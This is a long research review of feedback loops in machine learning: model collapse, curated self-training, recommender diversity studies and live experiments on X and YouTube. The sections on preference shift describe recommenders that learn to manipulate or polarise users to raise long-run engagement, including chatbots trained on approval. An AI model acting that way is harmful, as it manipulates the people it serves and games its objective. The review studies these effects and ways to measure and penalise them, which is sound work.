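A generative model, which produces text or images, can train on its own outputs without anyone reacting to them. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality or variety *model collapse*. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) recount in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that the first studies found catastrophic degradation when each model trained only on the previous model's outputs. Bertrand and others later found that the process can be stable if the training data still include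 real data.

Chance alone can cause a collapse when new data replace the old. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions Macs, and each version of a model trains on 1,000 sentences drawn from the previous version. A given sample has a 37% chance of containing no such sentence, in which case the topic cannot return. More common topics drift too. A topic that starts at a 10% share is typically off by about 9 percentage points after 100 generations.

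If the developer keeps the original data and adds each new sample to it, the typical error never exceeds about 1.2 points. Each new sample is a smaller share of the total than the last, so its random errors matter less.

Adding data helps less when the error is always in the same direction. Suppose each model overstates a topic's share by 1 point compared with its training data. If the developer replaces the data each round, the data are 50 points off after 50 rounds. If the developer instead adds equal batches to the original data, the excess is about 3.5 points after 50 rounds and keeps growing slowly. The excess stays bounded only if the developer keeps adding fresh human data, as in Taori and Hashimoto's formula.

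Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, simulated a model that predicts numbers, such as house prices. Values based on the model's predictions gradually replaced observations in a data set of fixed size. The researchers varied how often people used the predictions and how closely they followed them. When people used every prediction, the measured error shrank towards zero if they followed the predictions exactly and grew without limit if they departed from them widely. With occasional use, the error stayed about the same.

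The error shrank to zero as the model was increasingly compared with its own past predictions, so the low error doesn't show that its predictions improved. If buyers and sellers adopt a website's estimate as the price, the estimate will match the sale price regardless of what the house would otherwise have sold for. The study used synthetic data and linear models, so its thresholds are weak evidence about any real market.

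### Outputs that users select

Most users do not publish everything a model produces. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public data set JourneyDB contains these enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from an earlier model's outputs after users have filtered them.

Ferbach and colleagues assume every picture *x* has a reward *r*(*x*), which measures how much people like it. A user sees *K* pictures and picks one, with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its reward. The next model learns to imitate the chosen pictures perfectly.

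Suppose a model makes bright and dark pictures equally often, and users who see one of each pick the bright one 60% of the time. If each request produces two pictures, a quarter of the pairs contain two bright pictures and half contain one of each. The bright share of the chosen pictures is therefore 25% + (50% × 60%) = 55%. The next model, trained on the chosen pictures, makes 55% bright pictures, and its successor makes 60%. The share reaches 89% after ten rounds and almost 99% after twenty, even though users pick the dark picture in 40% of mixed pairs.

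Each model in this example reproduces its training data faithfully. Sampling keeps the model from exaggerating the data, but it cannot undo a preference that users apply again in every round.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that this happens in general. The average reward (more exactly, the average of *e* raised to the reward) increases each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so it grows fastest when outputs differ most in appeal. Pictures that people like equally well keep their relative shares, but in the end only those with the highest reward remain, so any remaining variety is among pictures tied for the highest reward.

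Offering more alternatives per request speeds up the process. When there are very many, *t* rounds of selection have the same effect as a common way of training a model on human preferences, in which a reward pulls the model away from its starting point and a penalty holds it close. After *t* rounds, the penalty is at 1/*t* of its original strength. A company that retrains its model on the outputs users keep can therefore optimise it for their tastes without deciding to.

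Real data also limit this process. If half of each training set in the example came from the original, evenly divided pictures, the bright share would settle at about 55%. More generally, the researchers prove that the model stays within a fixed distance of the reference data as long as selected outputs make up less than 1/*K* of the training set, where *K* is the number of alternatives per request. With four alternatives, the limit is a quarter.

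The team tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, with a classifier in place of human users. The model generated 50,000 images per round, and the selection step kept 2,500. When selection favoured images that the classifier rated as likely to show aeroplanes, the outputs collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. In another run, selection favoured images of any category with high confidence scores from the classifier. The ten categories still became steadily more unequal, because some tended to receive higher scores than others. When filtered images made up only a third of the training data and the rest were real, the categories stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

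### Assumptions that fail in real products

None of these experiments involved people responding to a live system. The theories behind them also leave out features that most products have.

Users have memories and habits, so returning to last month's model may not bring back last month's responses. Those who learned to ignore Bing's ads, for example, did not lose the habit as soon as the page improved. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) describes a recommender's data at each step as depending on the data from all earlier steps. Perdomo and colleagues, by contrast, assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data.

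The requirement that data change gradually with the model's parameters fails whenever a system shows a ranked list. If two articles have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the parameters can swap them, and most of the exposure moves from one to the other at once. The urn in which the leader takes everything has the same kind of jump at the point where the two articles tie. Showing articles in proportion to their scores makes the response smoother, but the system then sometimes displays the lower-scoring one.

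Neural networks do not generally satisfy the condition on the loss, because their loss can have many low points as a function of the weights. Two networks with different weights can make identical predictions, and users react only to the predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore models the data as depending on a network's predictions instead of its weights.

The results on human data depend on a source of data that the system does not influence. A photo site may have such a source if many users write tags without seeing a suggestion, but a recommender that learns only from clicks does not, because users can click only on items the system chose to show them. Even when people write the labels themselves, the operator may not know which ones they copied from the model.

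Ferbach and colleagues also treat users' preferences as fixed and shared. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets preferences change along with the model and finds that tastes may drift and outputs may lose diversity. Reference data still stabilise the process in this version, but their composition influences where the model and users end up, so someone has to choose it.

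To estimate ε, which measures how strongly the data react to the model, an operator has to deploy different models and compare the resulting data. Perdomo and colleagues expect the operator not to know the function *D*, and a log gathered under a single model shows only one of its values.

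## Popularity and variety on recommendation platforms

A recommender can make each person's choices more varied while making different people's choices more alike, so researchers measure these effects separately. *Individual variety* is how widely one person spreads her choices over different items. *Collective variety* is how evenly all users together spread their choices over the catalogue. When a few items take most of the sales or plays, collective variety is low and *concentration* is high. *Similarity* between users is how much their choices overlap.

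*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with four users and four items, such as podcasts. At first each user plays one podcast, and no two play the same one. A recommender then leads all four users to play podcasts A and B.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Podcasts per user | 1 | 2 |
| Plays of A, B, C and D | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 0, 0 |
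| Concentration (Gini coefficient) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Similarity (average overlap between two users) | 0 | 1 |

Each user's variety has doubled, but half the catalogue has lost its audience.

The *Gini coefficient* is the average difference in plays between two items drawn at random (the same item can be drawn twice), divided by twice the average number of plays per item. After the change, the average difference is 2 and the average number of plays is 2, so the coefficient is 2 / (2 × 2) = 0.5. The coefficient is 0 when all items are equally popular and approaches 1 when one item in a large catalogue has all the plays. The overlap in the last row is the *Jaccard index*, the number of items both users have chosen divided by the number at least one has chosen.

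Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, showed that recommenders can help individual people discover new products even as sales across the market concentrate on fewer products.

### Training once and training repeatedly

Few studies isolate the effect of retraining. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) tried to do so with a simulation in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. Their 100 simulated users had fixed preferences and chose one item per round, influenced partly by its rank in the list. In one version, each recommender trained once, after 50 rounds, and then ran for 50 more. In the other, it trained after ten rounds and again after every later round. The benchmark was an ideal recommender that ranked items by their true value to each user.

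When the recommender was trained only once, the choices of users with similar tastes overlapped slightly more than they would have under the ideal recommender, but the excess soon faded. With repeated training, the overlap exceeded the ideal under every method except random recommendation. It also kept growing without making users better off, and the users who got the least value from their choices tended to be those whose choices overlapped most with a neighbour's. Retraining may not explain the whole difference between the two versions, because the first training used 50 rounds of data in one and only ten in the other.

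Chaney and colleagues also found that two of the methods made users about equally similar to one another, but one of them concentrated consumption more. A platform that monitors only similarity or only concentration can therefore miss a change in the other.

### Two simulated years of monthly retraining

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) based the simulation in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* on records of real behaviour. One data set covers 1,021 Amazon customers and 1,448 items, which appear to be kinds of product, such as coffee, rather than single products. The other covers 366 users of the music site Last.fm and 9,254 artists. The researchers fitted each recommender to the first months of data and then simulated the next 24 months. Each day, every simulated person made as many choices as the real person had.

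The main setting was the *adoption rate*, the share of choices in which people follow the system's suggestions. When a simulated customer followed the recommender, she picked from a list of 20 items and was more likely to pick those with higher scores. Otherwise she chose from her own pool, which was 40% items popular with everyone, 40% items she had often chosen before, and 20% items new to her. At the end of each month, the recommender retrained on the accumulated choices. In the second year, it used only the latest twelve months plus the original data.

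The team compared eight recommenders. Six learn only from records of who chose what: ItemKNN, BPR, NeuMF, NGCF, SpectralCF and SGL. The simplest of these, ItemKNN, recommends items that often occur together with a person's earlier choices. The other two, DeepFM and DCN-V2, also use descriptions of the users and items. The table shows how the results at 24 months changed as the adoption rate rose from 0 to 100%.

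| Measure | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Individual variety | Changed little, with a clear rise under some models | Rose sharply under all eight models |
| Concentration | Rose under most models; under SpectralCF the Gini coefficient went from 0.71 to 0.95 | Changed little, and was often highest at middling adoption rates |
| Similarity between users | More than doubled under SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2 | Rose by 15% at most, and fell slightly under ItemKNN |

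In one example from the Amazon data, raising the adoption rate from 20% to 80% under SpectralCF increased coffee purchases by 36% and reduced electrical outlet purchases by 86%.

The choice of model mattered as much as how often people followed its recommendations. Differences in coverage, the share of items a model recommends, may explain why. In an accuracy test run before the simulation, SpectralCF, DCN-V2 and BPR covered only about 2%, 4% and 7% of the Amazon items, while the other five models covered between 39% and 71%. Those three models later made customers most alike. On Last.fm, SpectralCF had the widest coverage, 57%, and left the distribution of listeners across artists almost unchanged. Eight models and two data sets are limited evidence, but an operator can check coverage before deployment. Wide coverage is also compatible with accuracy, since SGL covered the most Amazon items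 and was the most accurate model there on two of the three measures.

The rise in individual variety on Last.fm does not necessarily mean that people listened to more artists, because the researchers measured variety with a Gini coefficient over only the items each person had already chosen. Someone who divides her listening equally between two artists scores 0, and so does someone who divides it equally among twenty. Listeners mostly spread their plays more evenly over artists they already knew under SpectralCF, while less popular artists gained new listeners under ItemKNN.

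### Falling variety at a fixed adoption rate

Barlacchi and colleagues then held the adoption rate fixed and followed each simulation month by month. Individual variety fell over time under all eight models, on both data sets and at every adoption rate. A higher rate gave people more variety at the start, but variety then declined in much the same way.

In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues concluded from Amazon data that the loop broadens what each person buys while concentrating total demand. In their 2026 paper, they call the gain in individual variety illusory, a product of comparing end states instead of following people over time.

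That conclusion is too strong, because choices narrowed even at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody follows a recommendation and the recommender cannot be the cause. The narrowing there comes from the simulated customers' own choices, since 80% of the pool they choose from is already popular or already familiar to them.

The Gini coefficient may also contribute to the measured fall in variety. Suppose a customer buys coffee and one new product every month. After the first month she has bought each item once, and her Gini coefficient is 0. After a year she has bought coffee twelve times and twelve other products once each, and the coefficient is 0.42. By this measure her variety has fallen, although her habits have not changed.

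Comparing different adoption rates on the same date is a better way to learn what the recommendations caused. On Last.fm, higher adoption still goes with more individual variety after two years. The monthly curves show that variety declined despite this advantage.

Concentration rose on both data sets, but by less each month, so it seemed to be approaching a limit. In the theoretical models of degenerate loops, by contrast, interests can grow without limit. Similarity between users rose markedly on Amazon and fell very slightly on Last.fm, where 366 people had over 9,000 artists to choose from.

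### Recommenders built on language models

A language model can add another source of error because it can invent data. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) tested three ways of using one in a recommender. In the first, the language model guesses which of two items a user would prefer when neither has any recorded choices, and the guess is added to the training data. In the second, it writes profiles of users and items. In the third, it names the items to recommend. The tests used MovieLens film ratings, Amazon book records and Yelp records of local businesses.

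The researchers split each log at a date, trained on the earlier part and divided the later part into five periods. In each period, every active user received as many recommendations as items they had actually chosen. The software then recorded all the recommendations as the user's choices, and the system retrained on the enlarged log. The researchers describe this setup, with its 100% adoption rate, as a stress test rather than a realistic deployment.

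The invented data were often wrong from the start. On MovieLens, where the profiles could be checked against true answers, they gave the wrong occupation for 93% of users, the wrong age group for 74% and the wrong gender for 25%. Many users were described as film critics, which is not an occupation in the data set. In the system that named items directly, 4% of the recommended films, 7% of the books and 13% of the Yelp businesses did not exist.

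Over the five periods, the recommendations shifted further towards popular items. The invented facts persisted but mostly did not become more common. The error rate for occupation stayed above 93%, and the share of MovieLens users whom the profiles described as men rose only from 85.9% to 86.8%. Accuracy also declined. On MovieLens, recall (the share of a user's real choices that the system recommended) fell by up to 6% for the system that named items.

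This last result changed when the researchers replaced half of the recorded recommendations with items that users had actually chosen. Recall then rose by 24% over the same periods. The popularity bias and the invented facts remained, though generally at lower levels. This fits the theoretical result that fresh human data limit a loop's errors. Some of the improvement may also have come from training on more recent behaviour.

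Park and colleagues suspected that language models also create a new kind of loop. Earlier simulations of conventional recommenders, including Mansoury and others (2020), had linked repeated retraining to growing exposure for popular items. In the system that named items, users instead separated into two groups that differed little in their tastes or in the popularity of what they received. The distance between the groups in the model's internal representation grew from 3.7 to 9.3. But the researchers grouped users by how they clustered in the final period, which tends to make earlier periods look less divided. LightGCN, a conventional recommender analysed the same way, showed little or no such growth, so the method probably does not explain all of the growth in the other system.

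They also examined attention, the weights with which a language model draws on different parts of its input. At full adoption, the past item with the most weight was one the system itself had recommended earlier for 86% to 92% of users. In the mixed version, where half the choices were real, this fell to between 45% and 65%. If the input consisted mainly of recent items, these figures are close to what we would expect if the model gave its own past recommendations no special weight, since almost every recent item would be a past recommendation at full adoption and about half would be in the mixed version.

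### Experiments with real customers and listeners

Live experiments don't require assumptions about how people choose. In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, Lee and Hosanagar (2017) analysed a randomised experiment at a large North American online retailer, with 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. Some customers saw no recommendations, while others saw the output of collaborative filters, which recommend products that people with similar histories viewed or bought.

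The filters reduced the collective variety of sales across a wide range of product categories. Filters based on purchases had a larger effect than those based on views. Individual variety did not necessarily fall and could even rise, because recommendations led people to explore new products. But similar customers explored the same ones. These customers of a real shop followed the same pattern as the four podcast users.

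Niche products sold more with recommendations than without them, but they lost market share because sales of popular products grew by a larger percentage. For example, if sales of popular products rise from 900 to 1,200 while sales of niche products rise from 100 to 110, the niche share falls from 10% to 8.4%. A small producer's sales could therefore grow even as recommendations made the market more concentrated.

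Holtz and colleagues analysed a Spotify experiment and found the opposite on both counts. The experiment ran for two weeks in 2019 and covered 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on the service. All saw a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home page. For about half, a neural network chose the podcasts from each person's music listening and demographic details. The others saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their gender, age group and country.

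Personalised recommendations increased the average number of podcasts streamed by 28.9%. Each listener streamed a narrower mix of categories, such as comedy or true crime, but collective variety increased because listeners became less like one another.

The two experiments are compatible because they used different control groups and measured variety differently. The retailer's control group saw no recommendations, while Spotify's saw a list of popular podcasts that was the same for everyone in a demographic group. Replacing a shared list with a personal one would probably make what people listen to less alike. Lee and Hosanagar counted sales of individual products, while Holtz and colleagues counted podcast categories. A listener who switches from one famous comedy podcast to five obscure ones hears a wider variety of podcasts but not of categories.

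Other evidence from deployed systems agrees with the Spotify result for individuals. Holtz and colleagues cite a 2019 field experiment by Claussen and others in which personalisation reduced individual variety, including on parts of the website that were not personalised. They also review observational data from Spotify, where the music people chose themselves was more varied than what they heard through recommendations. Users whose listening became more varied over time also came to rely less on algorithms, and listeners with more varied habits were less likely to leave the service. These patterns do not establish cause, since people who want variety may search for music themselves.

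In the podcast experiment, two weeks of different exposure changed what people played. The effects faded quickly once the experiment ended, and listeners on average returned to the habits they would otherwise have had.

### Clicks that would have happened anyway

Companies often measure a recommender's influence by counting the clicks or sales that come from its recommendations. Lee and Hosanagar quote estimates that recommendations account for nearly 35% of sales at Amazon and 60% of media choices on Netflix. These counts include clicks and sales from people who would have found the item anyway. For example, someone buying winter gloves may click on a recommended hat that she was about to search for.

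In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) estimated how many clicks Amazon's recommendations caused. They used nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million people who had agreed to share them, covering 1.38 million products. They looked for days when visits to one product suddenly jumped while direct visits to the products recommended beside it stayed level. Any rise in clicks on the recommendations on those days probably came from the recommendations themselves, since general interest in the recommended products had not changed.

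Suppose that on a normal day a product page gets 100 visits and 12 clicks on its recommendations. After a television appearance, it gets 1,100 visits and 30 more clicks on the recommendations, a rate of 3% for the extra 1,000 visits. At that rate, the recommendations cause only 3 of the 12 clicks on a normal day, and the other 9 come from people who already wanted the recommended product.

Across more than 4,000 such jumps, the estimated rate was close to 3%, and recommendations caused only about a quarter of the clicks. About 30% of visits to product pages came through recommendations of all types. If the same proportion held for every type, recommendations would cause roughly 8% of all visits to product pages. Sharma and colleagues compare this with a randomised experiment on a Latin American shopping site, where recommendations increased page views per user by 5% to 9%.

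The estimate of a quarter may be too high for the site as a whole, because people would search harder if Amazon removed all its recommendations. It may also be too low, because the study's requirement of steady demand favoured products with less interesting recommendations. The sample over-represented popular products and e-books, and the study covered only the list of items that other customers had also bought.

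This finding implies that clicks overstate the success of a recommender trained on them, because people would have made many of the same choices without it. Feedback through these products may also be weaker than the click counts suggest, since much of the recorded demand would exist whatever the recommender displayed. These implications may not hold for an obscure item that people would never have searched for.

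### What live experiments leave constant

These live studies measure how people respond to what a system shows them, but not what happens when the system trains on those responses and the cycle repeats. Lee and Hosanagar compared showing recommendations with showing none. Spotify fixed both podcast lists before its experiment and did not update them while it ran. Sharma and colleagues measured immediate clicks. Live experiments on recommenders generally switch recommendations on or off, or compare two kinds, and few vary whether the model retrains on its own data. Chaney and colleagues varied the amount of retraining, but with simulated users.

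Barlacchi and colleagues say that researchers rely on simulation because access to companies' data is limited and observation periods are short. A longer experiment might still miss the effect of retraining, because platforms may train one model on the responses of all their users, including those in the control group. If each retraining makes that model favour popular items slightly more, an experiment comparing two page designs that both use it may find no difference, because concentration rises in both groups. To detect the effect, the platform would have to keep a separate model for each group and retrain only one of them, on the responses of that group's users.

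## When recommendations change the people who respond to them

In Spotify's podcast experiment, listeners went back to their old habits once the experimental recommendations ended, which suggests that their tastes had barely changed. When a recommender does change what people like or believe, researchers call this an induced *preference shift*. A log of clicks can't show whether such a shift has happened, because a system that is only discovering someone's existing tastes can produce the same log.

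### Two explanations for one log

Suppose a video app shows a woman 20 road races in March, and she clicks on 2. In June it shows her 20 mountain-bike videos, and she clicks on 12. One explanation is that her taste never changed. She would always have clicked on 10% of road races and 60% of mountain-bike videos, and the app took until June to find the kind she prefers. The other explanation is that in March she would have clicked on 10% of cycling videos of either kind, and watching them made her a fan who now clicks on 60% of both.

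The app could test whether her taste has changed by showing her road races again in June. We would expect her to click on 2 in 20 if her taste is fixed and 12 if it has changed. But a recommender that now ranks road races low will seldom run this test. Even 12 clicks would not prove that the app caused the change, since she may have bought a bicycle or made friends with a cyclist. To find the cause, the operator has to compare similar people who received different recommendations.

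Showing a viewer a wider range of videos fills gaps in the log but does not reverse a change in her taste.

### Scores and tastes that chase each other

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, modelled how preferences shift in a system based on matrix factorisation, a common method that describes each user and each item with a short list of numbers. To score an item for a user, the system multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. It converts a score *s* into a predicted chance of 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)) that the user will like the item, and recommends high-scoring items more often. After each response, it adjusts the user's numbers to bring the prediction closer to what the user did.

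The researchers assume that a person's real preferences are always slightly more extreme than the system's estimate. If the system predicts a chance above 50%, the real chance is higher still, and if it predicts one below 50%, the real chance is lower. A sensitivity between 0 and 1 sets the size of the gap. At a sensitivity of 0.5, their formula gives these values:

| Score | Predicted chance of liking the item | Real chance |
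|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 37.8% | 20.6% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 79.4% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 84.6% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 88.6% |

When the system predicts a 62% chance that a user will respond well, she does so 79% of the time, so the system raises the score. By the time it predicts 73%, her actual chance has risen to 85%. The gap narrows but never closes, so the score keeps growing. The same process drives negative scores further down.

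Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the system's only equilibrium is where every score is zero, and that any departure from it grows. The proof requires items to vary along every dimension the system uses, which is a mild condition. It also assumes that people's tastes always stay ahead of the system's estimate, which is a much stronger condition because it leaves the system no stable estimate to reach.

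Matrix factorisation also links similar items, so a growing taste for one can spread to others. The researchers simulated 100,000 items, a small share of them problematic, and users who were inclined towards problematic content from the start. Interest in ordinary items that resembled the problematic ones led the system to recommend the problematic ones too. The chance of a problematic recommendation kept rising even when only 0.1% of the items were problematic.

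The team then ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They selected users for whom more than 25% of the videos shown over a week probably contained borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules permitted. For about 37,000 of these users, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. A control group of the same size kept the usual ranking. Over three weeks, the treated users saw progressively less of this content than the control group, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

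The experiment measured what people saw and did, not what they liked. The extra interactions could mean that the system had overestimated a fixed interest in these videos, or that a real interest had grown and people were tired of the result. Either way, reducing exposure did not lower engagement on Facebook during those three weeks.

### Why a system can gain by changing its users

In that model, preferences shift as a side effect of ordinary learning, but a system trained to maximise long-run engagement can also learn to shift them. Suppose an app will make ten recommendations to a viewer with varied tastes. If it matches those tastes, she clicks half the time, for an average of 5 clicks. If it starts with three inflammatory political videos, she clicks on only 20% of them, but they turn her into a partisan who clicks on 90% of the next seven, for an average of 6.9 clicks. Training on total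 clicks would therefore favour the second plan, even though training on the next click alone would favour the first.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change in an algorithm's input data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. A recommender can predict clicks more accurately by modelling its users better or by making them more predictable. It can make them more predictable by changing what they like or by driving away those whose clicks are hard to predict.

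Training a system only on immediate results does not always remove this incentive. Krueger and colleagues tested programs that chose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lost a program half a point immediately but gained it a full point in the next round, so a program trained only on the current round should defect. Programs trained by ordinary gradient descent did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many programs in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Programs that happened to cooperate scored better and were copied, so cooperation often became common. A company that trains its recommenders on the next click, but keeps whichever version performed best over a month, could select for influence over users in the same way.

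In a simulated news recommender, population-based training raised accuracy faster and shifted users' interests faster and further. Under the simulation's rules, articles already changed users' interests and affected which users stayed, so the informative result is the difference between training methods.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) use the term *user tampering* for a recommender's manipulation of a person's opinions as part of a strategy to maximise long-term engagement. They describe two students, Alice and Bob, who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicks because his friends are in the photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to read the next article on federal politics. Users' interests affect their future clicks,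 and recommendations can affect those interests. A system trained by reinforcement learning can therefore earn more reward by changing opinions it has no direct record of, and a chatbot trained on users' approval can have a similar incentive. In the paper's simulation, a standard learning method consistently learned to polarise users with early political recommendations, which made later ones more successful.

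### Estimating a shift before deployment

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes checking how a recommender would change people's preferences before releasing it. The method trains a model on old logs to infer people's changing preferences from their choices, then uses it to simulate how those preferences would develop under the new system. Clicks alone fit more than one explanation, so the method has to assume how a person with given preferences chooses from a list. If that assumption is badly wrong, the inferred preferences will be too.

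They tested the idea on simulated users who chose more predictably when they had certain tastes. One recommender maximised immediate engagement and another maximised long-run engagement. A third also aimed for long-run engagement, but its training gave equal weight to how much users would have valued their choices under two other sets of preferences: the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed under random recommendations. The table gives the total value of users' choices, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

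| Preferences used to value the choices | Immediate engagement | Long-run engagement | Long-run with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Developed under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run system achieved the highest engagement by moving users towards one region of tastes, where they chose things they would originally have slightly disliked. The penalty prevented most of this shift but reduced engagement by 30%, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. The penalised system also had less engagement than the one trained on immediate clicks.

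All three rows depend on users' real preferences, which no operator knows. When the researchers used preferences inferred from logs, they overestimated the unpenalised long-run system's combined score as 8.9 instead of 6.3, but still ranked it below the penalised one.

All these results about incentives come from theory and simulation. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built an environment that rewarded manipulation, and they wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice.

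### Live evidence from X and YouTube

The clearest evidence from a live platform that a feed can change people comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed people's opinions instead of inferring them from clicks. The researchers recruited active American users of X in the summer of 2023, when X let people choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

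People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one ended up with views on policy and current events that were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those of people who stayed on the chronological feed. For example, about 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed. Party allegiance and hostility between parties did not detectably change. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on political views.

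Gauthier and colleagues explain this asymmetry partly through the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by conservative activists, and people who switched to it became more likely to follow such accounts. The researchers say that users kept following these accounts after the algorithm was turned off, but the evidence is indirect. They collected each list of followed accounts only once, after the final survey, so they did not track whether any individual kept a particular account. Among people who had started on the algorithmic feed, the rate of following conservative accounts differed by only 0.2 percentage points between those who left it and those who stayed. We would expect a small difference if few people unfollowed anyone, but the people who left the algorithm were a different group from those whose new follows the experiment had caused.

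New follows can keep affecting the feed without any retraining. X builds its chronological feed from the accounts a user follows, and the algorithm had changed whom people followed. Among people who started the study on the chronological setting, those who spent the experiment on the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who kept their original setting.

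Because assignment was random, the study gives strong evidence that switching the algorithm on had an effect. The reason for the asymmetry is less certain, because people had chosen their original feeds and unmeasured differences between the groups could explain part of it. The results also appear to come mainly from Republicans and independents, and they cover one platform in one summer.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) asked what real viewers would have watched if they had only followed YouTube's recommendations. Four logged-in bots first watched the same 60 videos from one person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. Of the other three, one always took the top recommendation in the sidebar, one chose at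 random from the sidebar recommendations, and one chose at random from those on the homepage.

The researchers used 125 histories, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right videos. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the real people had, and the gap was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. Real people who had just watched several far-right videos also generally went on to more partisan content than these bots did.

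In a second experiment, bots switched from a far-right viewer's history to a moderate viewer's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos of the switch, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. A longer far-right history made the homepage slower to adjust but had little effect on the sidebar.

These findings are good evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers to ever more extreme videos, at least since the company changed its algorithm in 2019. But the study did not test whether recommendations change viewers' tastes, because bots have no tastes and Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the real viewers' choices as their own preferences, although earlier recommendations may have helped form them. A recommender can offer milder videos than a viewer would choose today and still have helped form her taste years ago. The bots also compressed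 several months of viewing into two or three days, so the experiment could have missed slower reactions by YouTube's system.

### Which changes are objectionable

Books, teachers and friends change people's preferences too, and a viewer who takes up mountain biking because of an app may be glad she did. Researchers who worry about preference shift accept this. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision alarm, which is meant to make drivers brake and changes its own data by doing so. They also don't object to preferences that change because of good arguments or evidence.

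They object to a system that improves its score by changing people when its designers meant it to serve the interests people already had, especially if those people would not endorse the influence. They want to remove the incentive to change preferences without creating an incentive to preserve them, because a system rewarded for keeping tastes fixed might stop people from learning anything new.

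However, looking only at incentives misses accidental harm. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the recommender trained on immediate engagement also changed people's tastes, though less than the long-run system did. The researchers therefore compare the change with a baseline. A person's starting preferences would be too strict a baseline, because any change would then count as suspect. The ideal baseline is the tastes she would develop if she could examine everything available and choose freely. Nobody can observe those, so the researchers use the tastes she would develop under random recommendations. They treat a large departure from this baseline as a reason to investigate, and accept that the method will sometimes penalise harmless changes.

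Random recommendations are not a neutral baseline either, because they reflect whatever the catalogue contains. On a site full of inflammatory videos, most random recommendations would be inflammatory. In the simulation, users' tastes also drifted under random recommendations, but in the opposite direction from their drift under the trained systems.

Asking people whether they approve of the change does not fully solve the problem, because they answer with their current preferences. Measuring engagement has the same weakness, since a system that completely replaced someone's preferences would still score well as long as she kept clicking. Carroll and colleagues therefore value each choice under all three sets of preferences, without claiming that any one of them is the right standard.

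## Retrieval and routing in support systems

A customer's problem usually has a correct solution that doesn't depend on her tastes or on what the support system shows her. Companies rarely record that solution separately from what the system did and how staff and customers responded, so a system trained on these records can learn its own past mistakes as if they were correct.

Suppose a customer tells a travel company that it charged her twice for a cancelled booking. A router sends her message to a team. A retriever searches the company's policies and past cases, and a language model drafts a reply from the results. A staff member then sends, edits or discards the draft. Each step produces data that the company can use to update the system.

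| Step | What the software records | What the record can update | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | The team that received the ticket and the team that closed it | The router | Staff answer a ticket that belonged to another team |
| Retrieval | The documents found and the ones staff used | The retriever | Nobody judges the documents that the search missed |
| Drafting | The draft and whether staff sent it | The language model | Staff send a draft that reads well but cites the wrong policy |
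| Reply | The final text and the closed case | The search index | A wrong answer looks like a solved case |

### Routing mistakes that staff absorb

Suppose the router sends 20 of 100 tickets to the wrong team. Staff reassign 12 of them and answer the other 8 themselves, because they know enough to help or because reassigning a ticket would take longer. If the company counts a ticket as correctly routed when the team that first received it also closed it, the company will measure 88% accuracy when the true figure is 80%.

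If developers then treat the closing team as the right answer, 92 of the 100 training labels are correct and 8 teach the router to repeat its mistakes. When tested on the same log, a perfect router would score 92%, while one that had learned all eight errors would score 100%.

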